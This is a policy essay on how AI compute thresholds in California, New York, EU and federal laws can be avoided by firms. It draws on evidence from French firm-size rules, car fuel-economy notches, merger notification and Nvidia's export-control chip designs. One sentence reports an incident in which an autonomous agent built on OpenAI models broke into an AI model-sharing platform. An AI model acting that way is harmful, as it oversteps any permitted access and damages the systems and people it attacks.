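# Drafting AI compute thresholds and good-faith clauses that are hard for firms to exploit

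## What a compute threshold does and where the law uses one

A compute threshold in an AI law is a number of arithmetic operations. A developer that uses more than that number to train a model takes on extra duties, such as publishing a safety plan or reporting serious incidents. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, the first such threshold in force was in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. President Trump revoked the order on returning to office, but the European Union and three American states have since written compute thresholds into statute, and bills before the US Congress would do the same nationally.

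Because the threshold determines which developers are covered (subject to the duties), firms can plan around it. A developer that would rather not be covered can look for a way to build much the same model while staying below the threshold. How easy that is depends on the wording of the definition, and the wording depends on how developers train models.

### What the number counts

The models at issue are very large sets of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. To train a model, a developer's computers run a piece of data through it, measure the error in its prediction, adjust the weights slightly to reduce that error, and repeat the process over an enormous body of text. The process consists of additions and multiplications. Each one is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOPs used in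 training.

Compute is a total number of operations, not a speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* compares it to the distance a car has travelled, with a chip's operations per second as the speed. A hypothetical cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 operations a second in practice, would perform 4 × 10^19 a second in total. It would reach 10^26 operations, the figure in most American laws, in about 29 days. At $2 per chip per hour, renting the cluster for that long would cost about $140 million.

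Developers train models in stages. Pre-training comes first and is traditionally by far the largest stage. In it, the model acquires its general knowledge from a huge and varied body of data. In post-training, the developer shapes the model through fine-tuning (more training on a smaller set of examples chosen for a task) and reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers). Developers can also use distillation or synthetic data. Distillation trains a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model called the teacher. Synthetic data is training data that a model has produced. With either technique, part of the new model's ability comes from operations used to run or train a different model, and laws differ on whether those operations count toward the total.

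### Why lawmakers count operations

Legislators who write these laws care about dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without supervision. Nobody can test a model for these capabilities before it exists, so the laws use compute, which can be measured, as a proxy.

Training compute is linked to capability through scaling laws, the observed regularity that a model's prediction error falls fairly smoothly as compute, data and model size rise together. Compute predicts practical ability less reliably. While OpenAI was developing GPT-3, its early models did almost no better than chance at arithmetic, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Post-training can also add a good deal of ability for comparatively few operations. A compute figure therefore gives only a reasonable first guess at what a model can do. *Training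 Compute Thresholds*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, concludes that compute is the best available first filter for finding models that deserve scrutiny, but that regulators should not use it alone to decide what precautions a developer must take.

Legislators chose a compute threshold anyway because of its practical advantages. A developer has to budget for chips before a training run starts, so it can estimate the compute in advance and tell whether the law will apply. Runs that use a lot of compute are expensive, so universities and small companies stay below the threshold without needing a separate exemption. Outsiders can also, in principle, check the figure against hardware and records. California's legislature wrote much of this reasoning into its act. When the state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must consider whether a developer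 can tell before training that it will be covered, how complicated that is to determine, and whether anyone else can verify it. Outside verification is still largely unrealized because the leading laboratories usually keep their training figures secret from competitors.

### The thresholds as of December 2026

California, New York and Illinois use similar definitions and thresholds. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it, and places heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The full text is in the online archive AGORA as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's original RAISE Act of 2025 defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million in total on compute for frontier models, and it expressly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million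 in compute, according to a summary on JD Supra. An amendment then replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended act now defines a frontier model simply as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In July 2026, Illinois enacted definitions and thresholds that closely track those of the other two states, according to the same firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

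The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has the most detailed coverage test of any bill in Congress, combining the 10^26-operation threshold with tests of revenue and AI development spending. The AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown, uses a monetary threshold instead of one based on operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

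| Law or bill | Compute line | Further tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 operations, which creates a presumption of systemic risk | The Commission can also designate models below the line | In force; duties for these models since August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | Over 10^26 operations | More duties above $500 million annual revenue, counted with affiliates | In force since January 2026 |
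| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Over 10^26 operations | More duties from $500 million annual revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Tracks California's 10^26 | More duties above $500 million annual revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027; many duties begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), July 2026 text | Over 10^26 operations | Over 36 months: revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion; top tier above $5 billion and at least $10 billion | House bill, since revised |
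| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | Over $100 million in training compute at US cloud prices | At least $500 million earned from the system in the prior year | House bill, in committee |

The presumption in the first row is a conclusion that the law draws from a fact unless the firm disproves it. In Europe, the developer of a model above 10^25 operations may argue that the model does not carry systemic risk. Under California's definition, a model above the threshold is a frontier model even if it is harmless.

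Unlike an operations count, the dollar test in the last row depends on the rental price of chips. The invented training run above cost about $140 million at $2 per chip-hour and would meet the compute half of the Kill Switch Act's test. If the rental price fell to $1, the same run would cost $70 million and would no longer meet it.

Representative Lori Trahan has put forward a revised version of the FRONTIER Act, but Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original with her, is not formally attached to it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the revised version with two newer proposals, the MONITOR Act in the Senate and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Strengthening that power would give developers more reason to stay outside the definition.

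### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish a rule, which fixes in advance exactly what triggers a consequence, from a standard, which leaves an official to judge each case by a general aim. The FRONTIER Act's July text defines a frontier model with a rule, so two engineers with the same training logs should come close to agreeing on whether a model qualifies. It uses a standard to decide whether a very large developer has taken enough precautions. The precautions suffice if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether they do.

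A rule is easy to apply, and a developer knows where it stands before it spends anything. But developers can plan around a rule, and a single number will misclassify some cases even when nobody is trying to avoid it. Critics of SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, feared that a compute threshold nobody could update with other measures would come to cover routine models and miss smaller ones with worrying abilities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

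A standard reaches cases its drafters did not foresee, because officials apply its aim to each new case. But a developer may not learn that it is covered until a regulator or court rules, perhaps after it has spent hundreds of millions of dollars. In the meantime, cautious firms will comply when they don't need to, and bolder ones will risk not complying. Europe's presumption falls between a fixed threshold and a standard, because the number determines the initial answer but argument can change it.

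Even the numerical definitions leave room for dispute. California's total includes compute used for "other material modifications" to an earlier model, and deciding what is material takes judgement. The FRONTIER Act's equivalent term is "substantial modification", which the bill defines by changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights or adding a feature. Such changes are hard to measure in operations. The July text also refers to "subsection (l)" of section 2 for the compute figure, but section 2 has only numbered paragraphs. A court could probably work out what the drafters meant, but a firm's lawyers could dispute it.

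### Three ways a threshold can fail

A dangerous model can fall outside a compute threshold for reasons that need quite different fixes, and public debate tends to treat those reasons as the same.

Avoidance means arranging affairs so that the rule's words do not apply. Suppose a developer plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train a model in California. It instead uses 3 × 10^25 operations to have an existing model write synthetic data, then trains the new model on that data with 9 × 10^25. California's definition lists the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention generating data. The developer openly counts only 9 × 10^25 and treats itself as outside the law. A regulator could reply that the list is open because the act only specifies what the total "shall include", and a court would have to decide. The plan would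 fail in the EU, which counts synthetic data generation, and the total would exceed 10^25 there either way.

Evasion means breaking the rule and hiding it. Suppose the developer keeps its first plan and uses the full 1.2 × 10^26 operations for training, but leaves several weeks of reinforcement learning out of its records so that the total appears to be 9 × 10^25. The law already covers this model, so better wording would not help. Enforcement requires a way to check the count and a penalty large enough to matter. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). California is weak on checking because the transparency report that developers must publish has to state a model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its training compute. A developer that has hidden its count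 can therefore publish nothing and avoid stating a false number.

A threshold can also fail through no one's fault, by going out of date as developers learn to do more with fewer operations. The clearest case so far came to light on 4 December 2026. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released this year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported the remarks in *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The total includes post-training, as backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, so the figure is not low because stages were left out. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He added that a 10^26 threshold alone had not covered the Hugging Face incident, in which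 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into a platform for sharing AI models.

Anthropic does not appear to have been gaming the threshold. Efficient training is cheaper, and since June the company has asked for a lower threshold of 10^25 operations, which McCandlish expects to burden Anthropic more than most rivals. The efficiency gain is also roughly what earlier estimates implied. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites research finding that better algorithms are worth a doubling of training compute every nine months. At that pace a tenfold saving takes about 30 months, so results that needed 10^26 operations in October 2023, when Biden's order adopted that figure, would have needed about 10^25 by spring 2026.

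The fix is to change the number or add other tests. The FRONTIER Act's July text would let the regulator raise the thresholds but not lower them, which would not help against this kind of drift. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, doubt that regulators can update such triggers well, and would regulate large AI companies instead of models.

### Two drafting tools against avoidance

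A legislature has two main tools against avoidance. One is a tighter definition. California could close the gap in the example by adding synthetic data generation to its list. The definition would still be a rule, and developers could still tell whether it covers them. But each addition raises new questions about what to count, such as whether the total includes compute used to generate data that the developer made two years earlier for another project, or bought from a company whose model produced it. Drafters can also close only the gaps that someone has thought of.

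The other tool is an anti-circumvention clause, a provision that defeats or forbids steps taken to escape a rule. Such a clause might use a purpose test, which would let the regulator count the 3 × 10^25 operations anyway if the main purpose of the redesign was to escape the threshold. A good-faith requirement goes further and obliges the developer to act honestly toward the rule's aim as well as comply with its wording. Both can reach schemes that nobody foresaw, but both bring back the uncertainty of a standard, which the drafters chose a number to avoid. Neither California's definitions nor those in the FRONTIER Act's July text contain such a clause.

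The synthetic data example shows why a drafter might hesitate. Developers also generate training data to make better models. If the engineers in the example had praised the quality of the data in one memo and noted in another that the new plan stayed under 10^26, the regulator would have to decide which was the reason for the project.

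## How firms respond to regulatory thresholds: the measured evidence

The developer that moved 3 × 10^25 operations into synthetic data is hypothetical, but firms in other industries have faced regulatory thresholds for decades. Economists have measured their responses, which fall into five groups.

| Response | What the firm does | What an AI developer near 10^26 operations might do |
|---|---|---|
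| Staying below | Does less of the regulated activity | Train a smaller model with 9 × 10^25 operations |
| Reshaping | Changes the measured quantity and keeps nearly everything else | Move work out of training and into data generation that the law does not count |
| Splitting | Divides one activity into parts that each fall below the threshold | Spread the operations across several models or companies |
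| Shifting the timing | Acts before the rule starts, or spreads the activity over several periods | Finish a large run before the law takes effect |
| Misreporting | Crosses the threshold and gives a false number | Leave weeks of reinforcement learning out of the records |

Misreporting is evasion in almost any legal system. The other four responses are usually lawful unless the rule contains an anti-circumvention clause. Staying below the threshold may even be what the legislature wanted, since a smaller model is safer if compute tracks danger. Reshaping and splitting are worse for the public because they reduce the measured number without necessarily reducing the danger. An official who sees only the final number cannot tell which of the five responses produced it.

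### Bunching

Economists usually find these responses by looking for bunching, an unusual cluster of firms or products just on the favourable side of a threshold. Suppose that a law puts extra duties on firms with 50 or more employees. Small firms are more common than large ones, so without the law the number of firms would fall smoothly as size rises. The economist fits a curve to the counts well away from 50, where the law should have little influence, and extends it across the sizes near 50. The difference between the curve and the actual counts is the estimated response. With invented numbers:

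| Employees | 48 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 52 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms the curve predicts | 182 | 176 | 170 | 165 | 160 |
| Firms in the data | 200 | 260 | 100 | 140 | 153 |
| Difference | +18 | +84 | −70 | −25 | −7 |

The data contain 102 more firms than the curve predicts at 48 and 49 employees, and 102 fewer at 50 to 52. This suggests that about a fifth of the firms that would have had 50 to 52 employees appear in the data with 48 or 49. Some may have stopped hiring, and others may have used agency workers or left people off a form. To separate these explanations, an economist needs a second record of the same firms, such as payroll data to compare with the declared headcount. Rounding also distorts the data, because people who estimate a headcount tend to write 50, which adds a spike unrelated to the law.

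Many French labour laws, including the duty to set up a works council, apply to firms with at least 50 employees. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) estimates the cost of these laws using data on the population of French firms from 1995 to 2007. It adds the laws to Robert Lucas's 1978 model, in which abler managers run larger firms. In the model, some managers who could run a firm slightly larger than 49 employees stay at 49 because they make more profit there than they would at the larger size after paying for the duties. A stronger distortion in firm sizes around 50 implies a higher cost, which the paper estimates as equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour.

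The wider economic damage is less certain because the estimate depends on an assumption about wages. The published *Firm size distortions and the productivity distribution* estimates the welfare cost at 3.4% of GDP in the baseline case, where French wages adjust only partly, and 1.3% if they can fall freely.

Firms avoid crossing a threshold when their managers judge that crossing would cost more than staying below it. The same numerical threshold can therefore produce heavy avoidance under one law and almost none under another.

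### Small changes at a large step

The US Gas Guzzler Tax, created in 1978, applies to cars with poor fuel economy and rises in steps. The tax is $1,000 on a car rated at 22.4 miles per gallon and zero on one rated at 22.5, which uses about 2.4 gallons less fuel a year if driven 12,000 miles. Fuel-economy labels also have steps because they round to whole numbers, so 29.4 appears as 29 and 29.5 as 30.

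Economists call such a step a notch. *Car notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2012) found that automakers manipulate fuel-economy ratings precisely, so that a car just qualifies for better treatment under the tax or on the label. R&D World quoted Slemrod describing the incentive as one to "marginally re-engineer" a car. Sallee and Slemrod also studied a 2007 Canadian scheme that taxed fuel-inefficient cars and gave rebates for efficient ones.

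This is a mild form of reshaping. The cars met the number on the official test without relying, as Volkswagen's diesels did, on software that cut emissions only during a test. But the public got almost nothing for the $1,000 in tax forgone on each car. A notch rewards the last tenth of a mile per gallon far more than any earlier improvement, so engineers concentrate on that last tenth.

The American AI laws contain similar notches. California's act imposes no duties for a model trained with 9.9 × 10^25 operations but several for one trained with 1.01 × 10^26. A legislature could phase the duties in over a range of compute, so that a small reduction in operations would save only a small amount of work. The state laws already do some of this by reserving the heaviest duties for developers with revenue above $500 million, although that revenue test is itself a notch.

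### What firms did when a threshold rose

The French and American car studies concern thresholds that did not change, but in US merger law a threshold changed suddenly. The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act requires US firms to notify the antitrust agencies before a merger above a certain size. Stapp (2019) reports in *New Paper Reveals "Stealth" Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden* that a 2001 amendment raised that size from $15 million to $50 million.

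*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) estimates the amendment's effect by comparing the change among newly exempt deals with the change over the same period among deals whose treatment stayed the same. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of a general boom or slump in mergers. Antitrust investigations of the newly exempt deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors rose sharply. Wollmann attributes effectively all of the rise to firms responding to the loss of scrutiny.

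These firms had no need to disguise their mergers, because the amendment had not changed which mergers were lawful. They expected nobody to examine the deals. Wollmann (2018), in *Online Appendix to "Stealth Consolidation"*, adds that the agencies seldom block a merger, because the parties restructure most challenged deals. The notification duty therefore had much of its effect through negotiation and by deterring firms from proposing some deals.

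Stapp objects that the study does not prove harm. A count of mergers between competitors does not show that customers paid more, and two small firms may merge to compete better with a large one. The objection is fair as far as prices are concerned, but it does not weaken the finding about how firms behaved. That finding is relevant to any power to raise a threshold in AI law, such as the one in the FRONTIER Act's July text. Newly exempt developers might not only stop filing reports but also take risks they had avoided while someone was reading those reports.

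Firms can also change a deal's legal form instead of its size. Nvidia, the dominant designer of AI chips, licensed the technology of Groq, a rival chipmaker, on a nonexclusive basis and agreed to hire its key employees rather than buying the company. The companies apparently did not notify the antitrust agencies. In March 2026 Senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal suggested that Nvidia may have breached the rule against transactions made to avoid notification, according to HSF Kramer's *When Is a Transaction That Avoids HSR a Transaction for Avoidance* (2026).

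### AI chip export controls, 2022 to 2026

Nvidia is also the central firm in the closest parallel to a compute threshold, US export controls on AI chips. Since October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has used numerical thresholds to decide which AI chips need a licence for sale to China. Nvidia has designed chips to fit those thresholds, and BIS has revised them.

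The main measure in the US chip export rules is total processing performance, which is roughly the number of operations a chip can perform each second (in trillions) multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Unlike training compute, it measures speed. The October 2022 rule required a licence only if a chip reached 4,800 on this measure and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more (Wilson Sonsini, *BIS Implements New Semiconductor and Supercomputer related Export Controls*). Connection speed seemed worth measuring because training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results.

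A chip needed a licence only if it met both tests. Nvidia's A100 had a connection speed of exactly 600. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which ran at 400 and kept the A100's other main specifications virtually unchanged, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports*. A spokesperson told Data Center Knowledge, in *Nvidia Skirts U.S. Export Controls to China with Alternative Chip*, that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and could not be programmed to exceed the limit. Nvidia also reduced the connection speed of its newer H100 to make the H800. The two models shipped to China in the hundreds of thousands, according to SemiAnalysis' *Wafer Wars*.

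The A800 and H800 were legal, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded that such chips could train AI models nearly as well as the ones it had restricted. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which the bureau issued that October, dropped the connection test, so a performance of 4,800 was enough on its own to restrict a chip. This change brought the A800 and H800 under the controls.

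The 4,800 threshold alone would not have stopped customers from buying more of a smaller chip. Two chips at 2,400 have the same processing performance as one at 4,800, and neither would have needed a licence. BIS could have lowered the threshold to 1,600, but CSET notes that this would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. BIS instead added a threshold for performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Newer designs fit more computing into each square millimetre, so density separates a small modern chip from a large old one. A chip with a performance of only 1,600 now needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) notes that BIS set that figure just below the A100's density of 6.04.

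The redraft also created a middle tier for weaker chips. A data-centre chip fell into this tier if it had a performance of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a performance of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Sellers had to notify the bureau before exporting such a chip to China, and officials then had 25 days to decide whether it needed a licence.

Chinese companies had been buying restricted chips through foreign subsidiaries, so the new rule also required a licence for sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever the buyer was located. Companies had also complained that the original technical notes allowed several ways to calculate performance. BIS agreed that the notes gave inconsistent results and rewrote them. For the year before the rewrite, two exporters acting in good faith could have calculated different figures for the same chip.

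Some companies asked for longer notice of the 2022 rule. BIS conceded little, answering that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts.

Nvidia responded to the 2023 redraft faster than to the first rule. On 9 November 2023, eight days before the new rule took effect, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023) reported that the company already had samples of three more chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. The H20 performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA's China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores*, which gives a processing performance of 148 × 16 = 2,368. The middle tier began at 2,400. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* puts the chip's density at 2.9, and the alternative test began at 3.2. The H20 therefore fell below both thresholds, by a little over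 1% on processing performance.

| Chip | Processing performance | Connection speed (GB/s) | Density | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.04 | Licence | Licence |
| A800 | About 4,992 | 400 | About 6.04 | No licence | Licence |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No licence | No licence until April 2025 |

The H20 was much slower than the H100 at arithmetic, so the redraft restricted training. But the redraft left out memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads from its memory. A chip running a finished model often spends more time loading weights from memory than calculating with them. Patel and colleagues found that one of the three new chips for China would run language models more than 20% faster than the H100, which China could not buy.

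BIS closed this gap by restricting the H20 by name. Nvidia (2025) disclosed that on 9 April 2025 the government had told it to obtain a licence for the H20 and for any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two, which also covered a slightly altered H20. Nvidia (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, so designing chips to fit a threshold had become a risk for the company too. In late July, however, the Trump administration signalled that it might allow H20 sales after all as part of a trade truce, according to Fortune (2025).

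In a January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) went further and agreed to consider licences for China case by case, subject to conditions, for chips with a processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The threshold now covered memory as well as processing. The processing limit was nearly nine times the 2,400 that Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under, and this political decision moved the threshold further than any workaround had. The rule names Nvidia's H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, among those that qualify.

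### Renting the chips instead

All of these rules concerned who could obtain a chip. CSET warned in 2023 that Chinese companies could still rent time on chips in data centres abroad, through cloud providers headquartered elsewhere. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, as data centres there sold computing to customers in China. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau had once advised that supplying computing capacity was outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

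By 2026 it was again unclear whether chip purchases through foreign subsidiaries needed a licence, because the US government had stopped enforcing part of its licensing rules a year earlier. Quartz (2026) reported questions about whether Chinese AI companies had acquired high-end chips through operations in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that exporters still needed licences for such sales.

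Regulating rented chips required a new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November. A seller now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies with headquarters in China, or in other countries under a US arms embargo, access to more than 12 million in combined processing performance, or about 758 H100 chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second, as in the earlier example of a training run, 758 of them would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations. The export threshold therefore covers customers that use far too little computing to fall under any American frontier law.

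The drafters evidently anticipated splitting. The total includes all data centres that are linked to work as one, even if the link is only digital. Sellers must find out who owns the data centre's customers, to guard against "corporate restructurings or spinoffs", according to the rule's preamble. If the data centre refuses to answer, the law presumes that the seller knew. The control also still applies after a chip is sold, so an operator that later takes on Chinese customers above the limit needs its own licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Operators that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain one.

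The new control leaves several gaps. It does not cover customers who rent chips in US data centres, because those chips have not left the country. It exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that suggests products or videos, so someone will have to check that customers who claim to be training one are doing so. A Chinese company might also rent from several unconnected operators, staying below the limit with each. An older control, which applies where such a company is a data centre's main user, would catch some of those arrangements but probably not a small tenancy in a large facility.

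BIS also asserted that its 2023 rule had covered rented computing all along. Morrison Foerster calls the bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. The bureau's reading may help it pursue old cases, but it exposes companies that relied on the earlier advice to liability for conduct they had reason to think was lawful. A legislature that wants firms to trust its definitions would do better to amend them openly.

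### Thresholds that firms count for themselves

Customers can test a chip's public specifications, but outsiders can't easily see how many users an online platform has. The EU's Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Each platform counts its own users and publishes the total every six months.

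Zalando, a German online fashion retailer, disputed its designation as a very large online platform under the EU's Digital Services Act, which sets the threshold at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando sells its own goods and also hosts outside sellers, and the act treats only the hosting as an online platform. More than 83 million people used the site each month, but Zalando argued that only about 31 million counted, a figure it derived from the outside sellers' share of sales. The European Commission used the larger number, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in September 2025. Zalando could not show which visitors had seen outside sellers' offers, so the Commission could presume that all of them had. The messaging service Telegram reported about 41 million EU users in early 2024, some 9% below the threshold, so a modest change in counting method could determine whether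 it qualifies.

Neither case proves misreporting, but both show how much honest counts can vary when the unit is vague. The Zalando ruling offers a workable answer by making a firm that cannot separate its figures bear the consequence. If an AI law adopted that presumption, a developer whose records mix a model's final training run with other work would be in much the same position.

### What carries over to AI developers

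The methods used in the French, car and merger studies need large numbers of firms, products or deals. Only a handful of companies train models near 10^26 operations, and each trains a few such models a year, which is too few to fit a smooth curve. Most of the compute figures are also secret. If an outside estimate can be wrong by a factor of two, it cannot distinguish a run of 9 × 10^25 operations from one of 1.8 × 10^26, so such estimates would not reveal a cluster below the threshold.

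A visible cluster would not establish motive either, because developers also stop training for ordinary reasons such as budgets, chip supply and better algorithms. For the reasons already given, Anthropic's disclosure about its 2026 Claude models does not document a deliberately limited training run.

The chip sequence is better evidence of what firms can do to avoid a threshold than of how motivated they will be to do it. It shows that engineers can hit a published number to within about 1% and can have samples ready before a redrafted rule takes effect. But Nvidia needed a licence to sell China a chip above the line, and it probably would not have got one. A developer above California's threshold can still release its model if it publishes the required documents and reports incidents. Today's state laws should therefore produce much less avoidance than the export rules did, and a federal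 law that could block a release should produce more than the state laws.

How firms respond also depends on how much ability their models would lose. Simply cutting a training run from 1.2 × 10^26 operations to 9 × 10^25 produces a weaker model, which few developers would accept to save some paperwork. Moving the same work into a category that the law does not count may barely reduce the model's ability. The A800 was attractive for a similar reason, since it gave up connection speed but kept its arithmetic speed. The list of counted operations therefore matters more than the exact threshold.

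Proving that a developer deliberately kept a run below a threshold would require inside evidence, such as a planning document that gives the threshold as the reason for the run's size, an engineer's testimony, or an admission. Nvidia freely admitted that it had designed the A800 to stay within the limits, because Chinese buyers needed to know the chip was legal. AI developers have no such customers to reassure and good reason to keep quiet, so the lack of public admissions is little evidence of how common the practice is.

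## Which operations count toward the total

Suppose a developer in California uses 3 × 10^25 operations to pre-train a model, the student, and then 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The developer's own larger model, the teacher, uses 1 × 10^25 operations to write synthetic data for the student. Training the teacher took 8 × 10^25. The developer also used a total of 1.5 × 10^25 on several training runs that it abandoned along the way.

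The whole project took 15.5 × 10^25 operations, 1.55 times California's threshold of 10^26. The student model's own pre-training and reinforcement learning took 5 × 10^25, half the threshold. Whether the law covers the student depends on which of the other three items count.

### Four sets of counting rules

California's SB 53, as reproduced by the California Department of Technology, counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications.

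The EU AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. Recital 111, in the act's preamble, extends this to activities meant to improve the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which expand on the recital, developers should generally count all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, apart from a list of exceptions that the Commission may change. The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on the guidelines.

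The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the large AI developers, gives its own guidance in a short brief, *Measuring Training Compute*. The fourth set of rules comes from a 2025 study that four outside experts wrote for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. It shares the title *Training Compute Thresholds* with an earlier paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI. The 2025 study recommends an "inclusionary by default" rule, under which an operation counts if it directly updates the final model's weights or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Despite the rule's name, a good deal of compute meets neither condition and is excluded.

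| Activity | SB 53 | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | *Training Compute Thresholds* (Joint Research Centre) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | No separate rule | Counts |
| Generating synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts unless the data is public | Not mentioned | Left out if other models could use the data |
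| Training a teacher | Not mentioned | Left out | Not mentioned | Left out |
| Discarded runs | Not mentioned | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Merging several models' weights | Unclear | All their training counts | Counts if the parts then train together | Counts, with any shared base counted once |
| Safety training | Counts | Counts | No exemption | Counts |
| Compute spent when the model is used | Not mentioned | Left out | Not mentioned | Left out |

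### Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

All four sets of rules count pre-training, and they differ on it only in detail. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum leave out recomputation, in which chips delete intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. The Forum also accepts shortcuts in the calculation that change the total by less than 5%. A developer whose true total was 1.04 × 10^26 could use such shortcuts to report 9.9 × 10^25, which is below 10^26.

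Executive Order 14110 did not mention fine-tuning. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025), written before President Trump revoked the order, described how a developer could exploit the omission by training a model below the threshold, continuing to train it on general data, and calling the second stage fine-tuning. Each stage would use fewer than 10^26 operations even if the two together used more. Pistillo and Villalobos read SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, as having a similar gap because it would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above the threshold. SB 53 closes the gap by counting later fine-tuning toward the original run's total.

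Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, either at once or over several rounds. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1% as much compute as pre-training, and many small developers do it. They derived the 15% figure from a 2022 scaling law in which a model's prediction error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.15. The error in the underlying experiments varies by about 1%, so it has to fall by about 2% for 95% confidence that the model has improved. A 2% reduction takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144 times the compute, an increase of 14.4%, which they rounded up to 15%.

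The arithmetic is correct, but the figure marks the smallest improvement an experimenter could reliably detect, which has no particular connection to danger. The scaling law also describes pre-training, and newer work suggests that reinforcement learning yields much more per operation. In 2025 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, and policy writers at Google DeepMind compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model probably built on it. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on difficult science questions and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems, though part of the gain came from letting o1-high reason for longer. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, although that figure is a guess. If it is right, a 15% rule would have ignored all of this training.

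The rule would also create a new loophole just below the threshold. A developer could pre-train with 9 × 10^25 operations, fine-tune with 1.3 × 10^25, and count only the pre-training operations, although the total is 1.03 × 10^26. California's simpler rule is better here.

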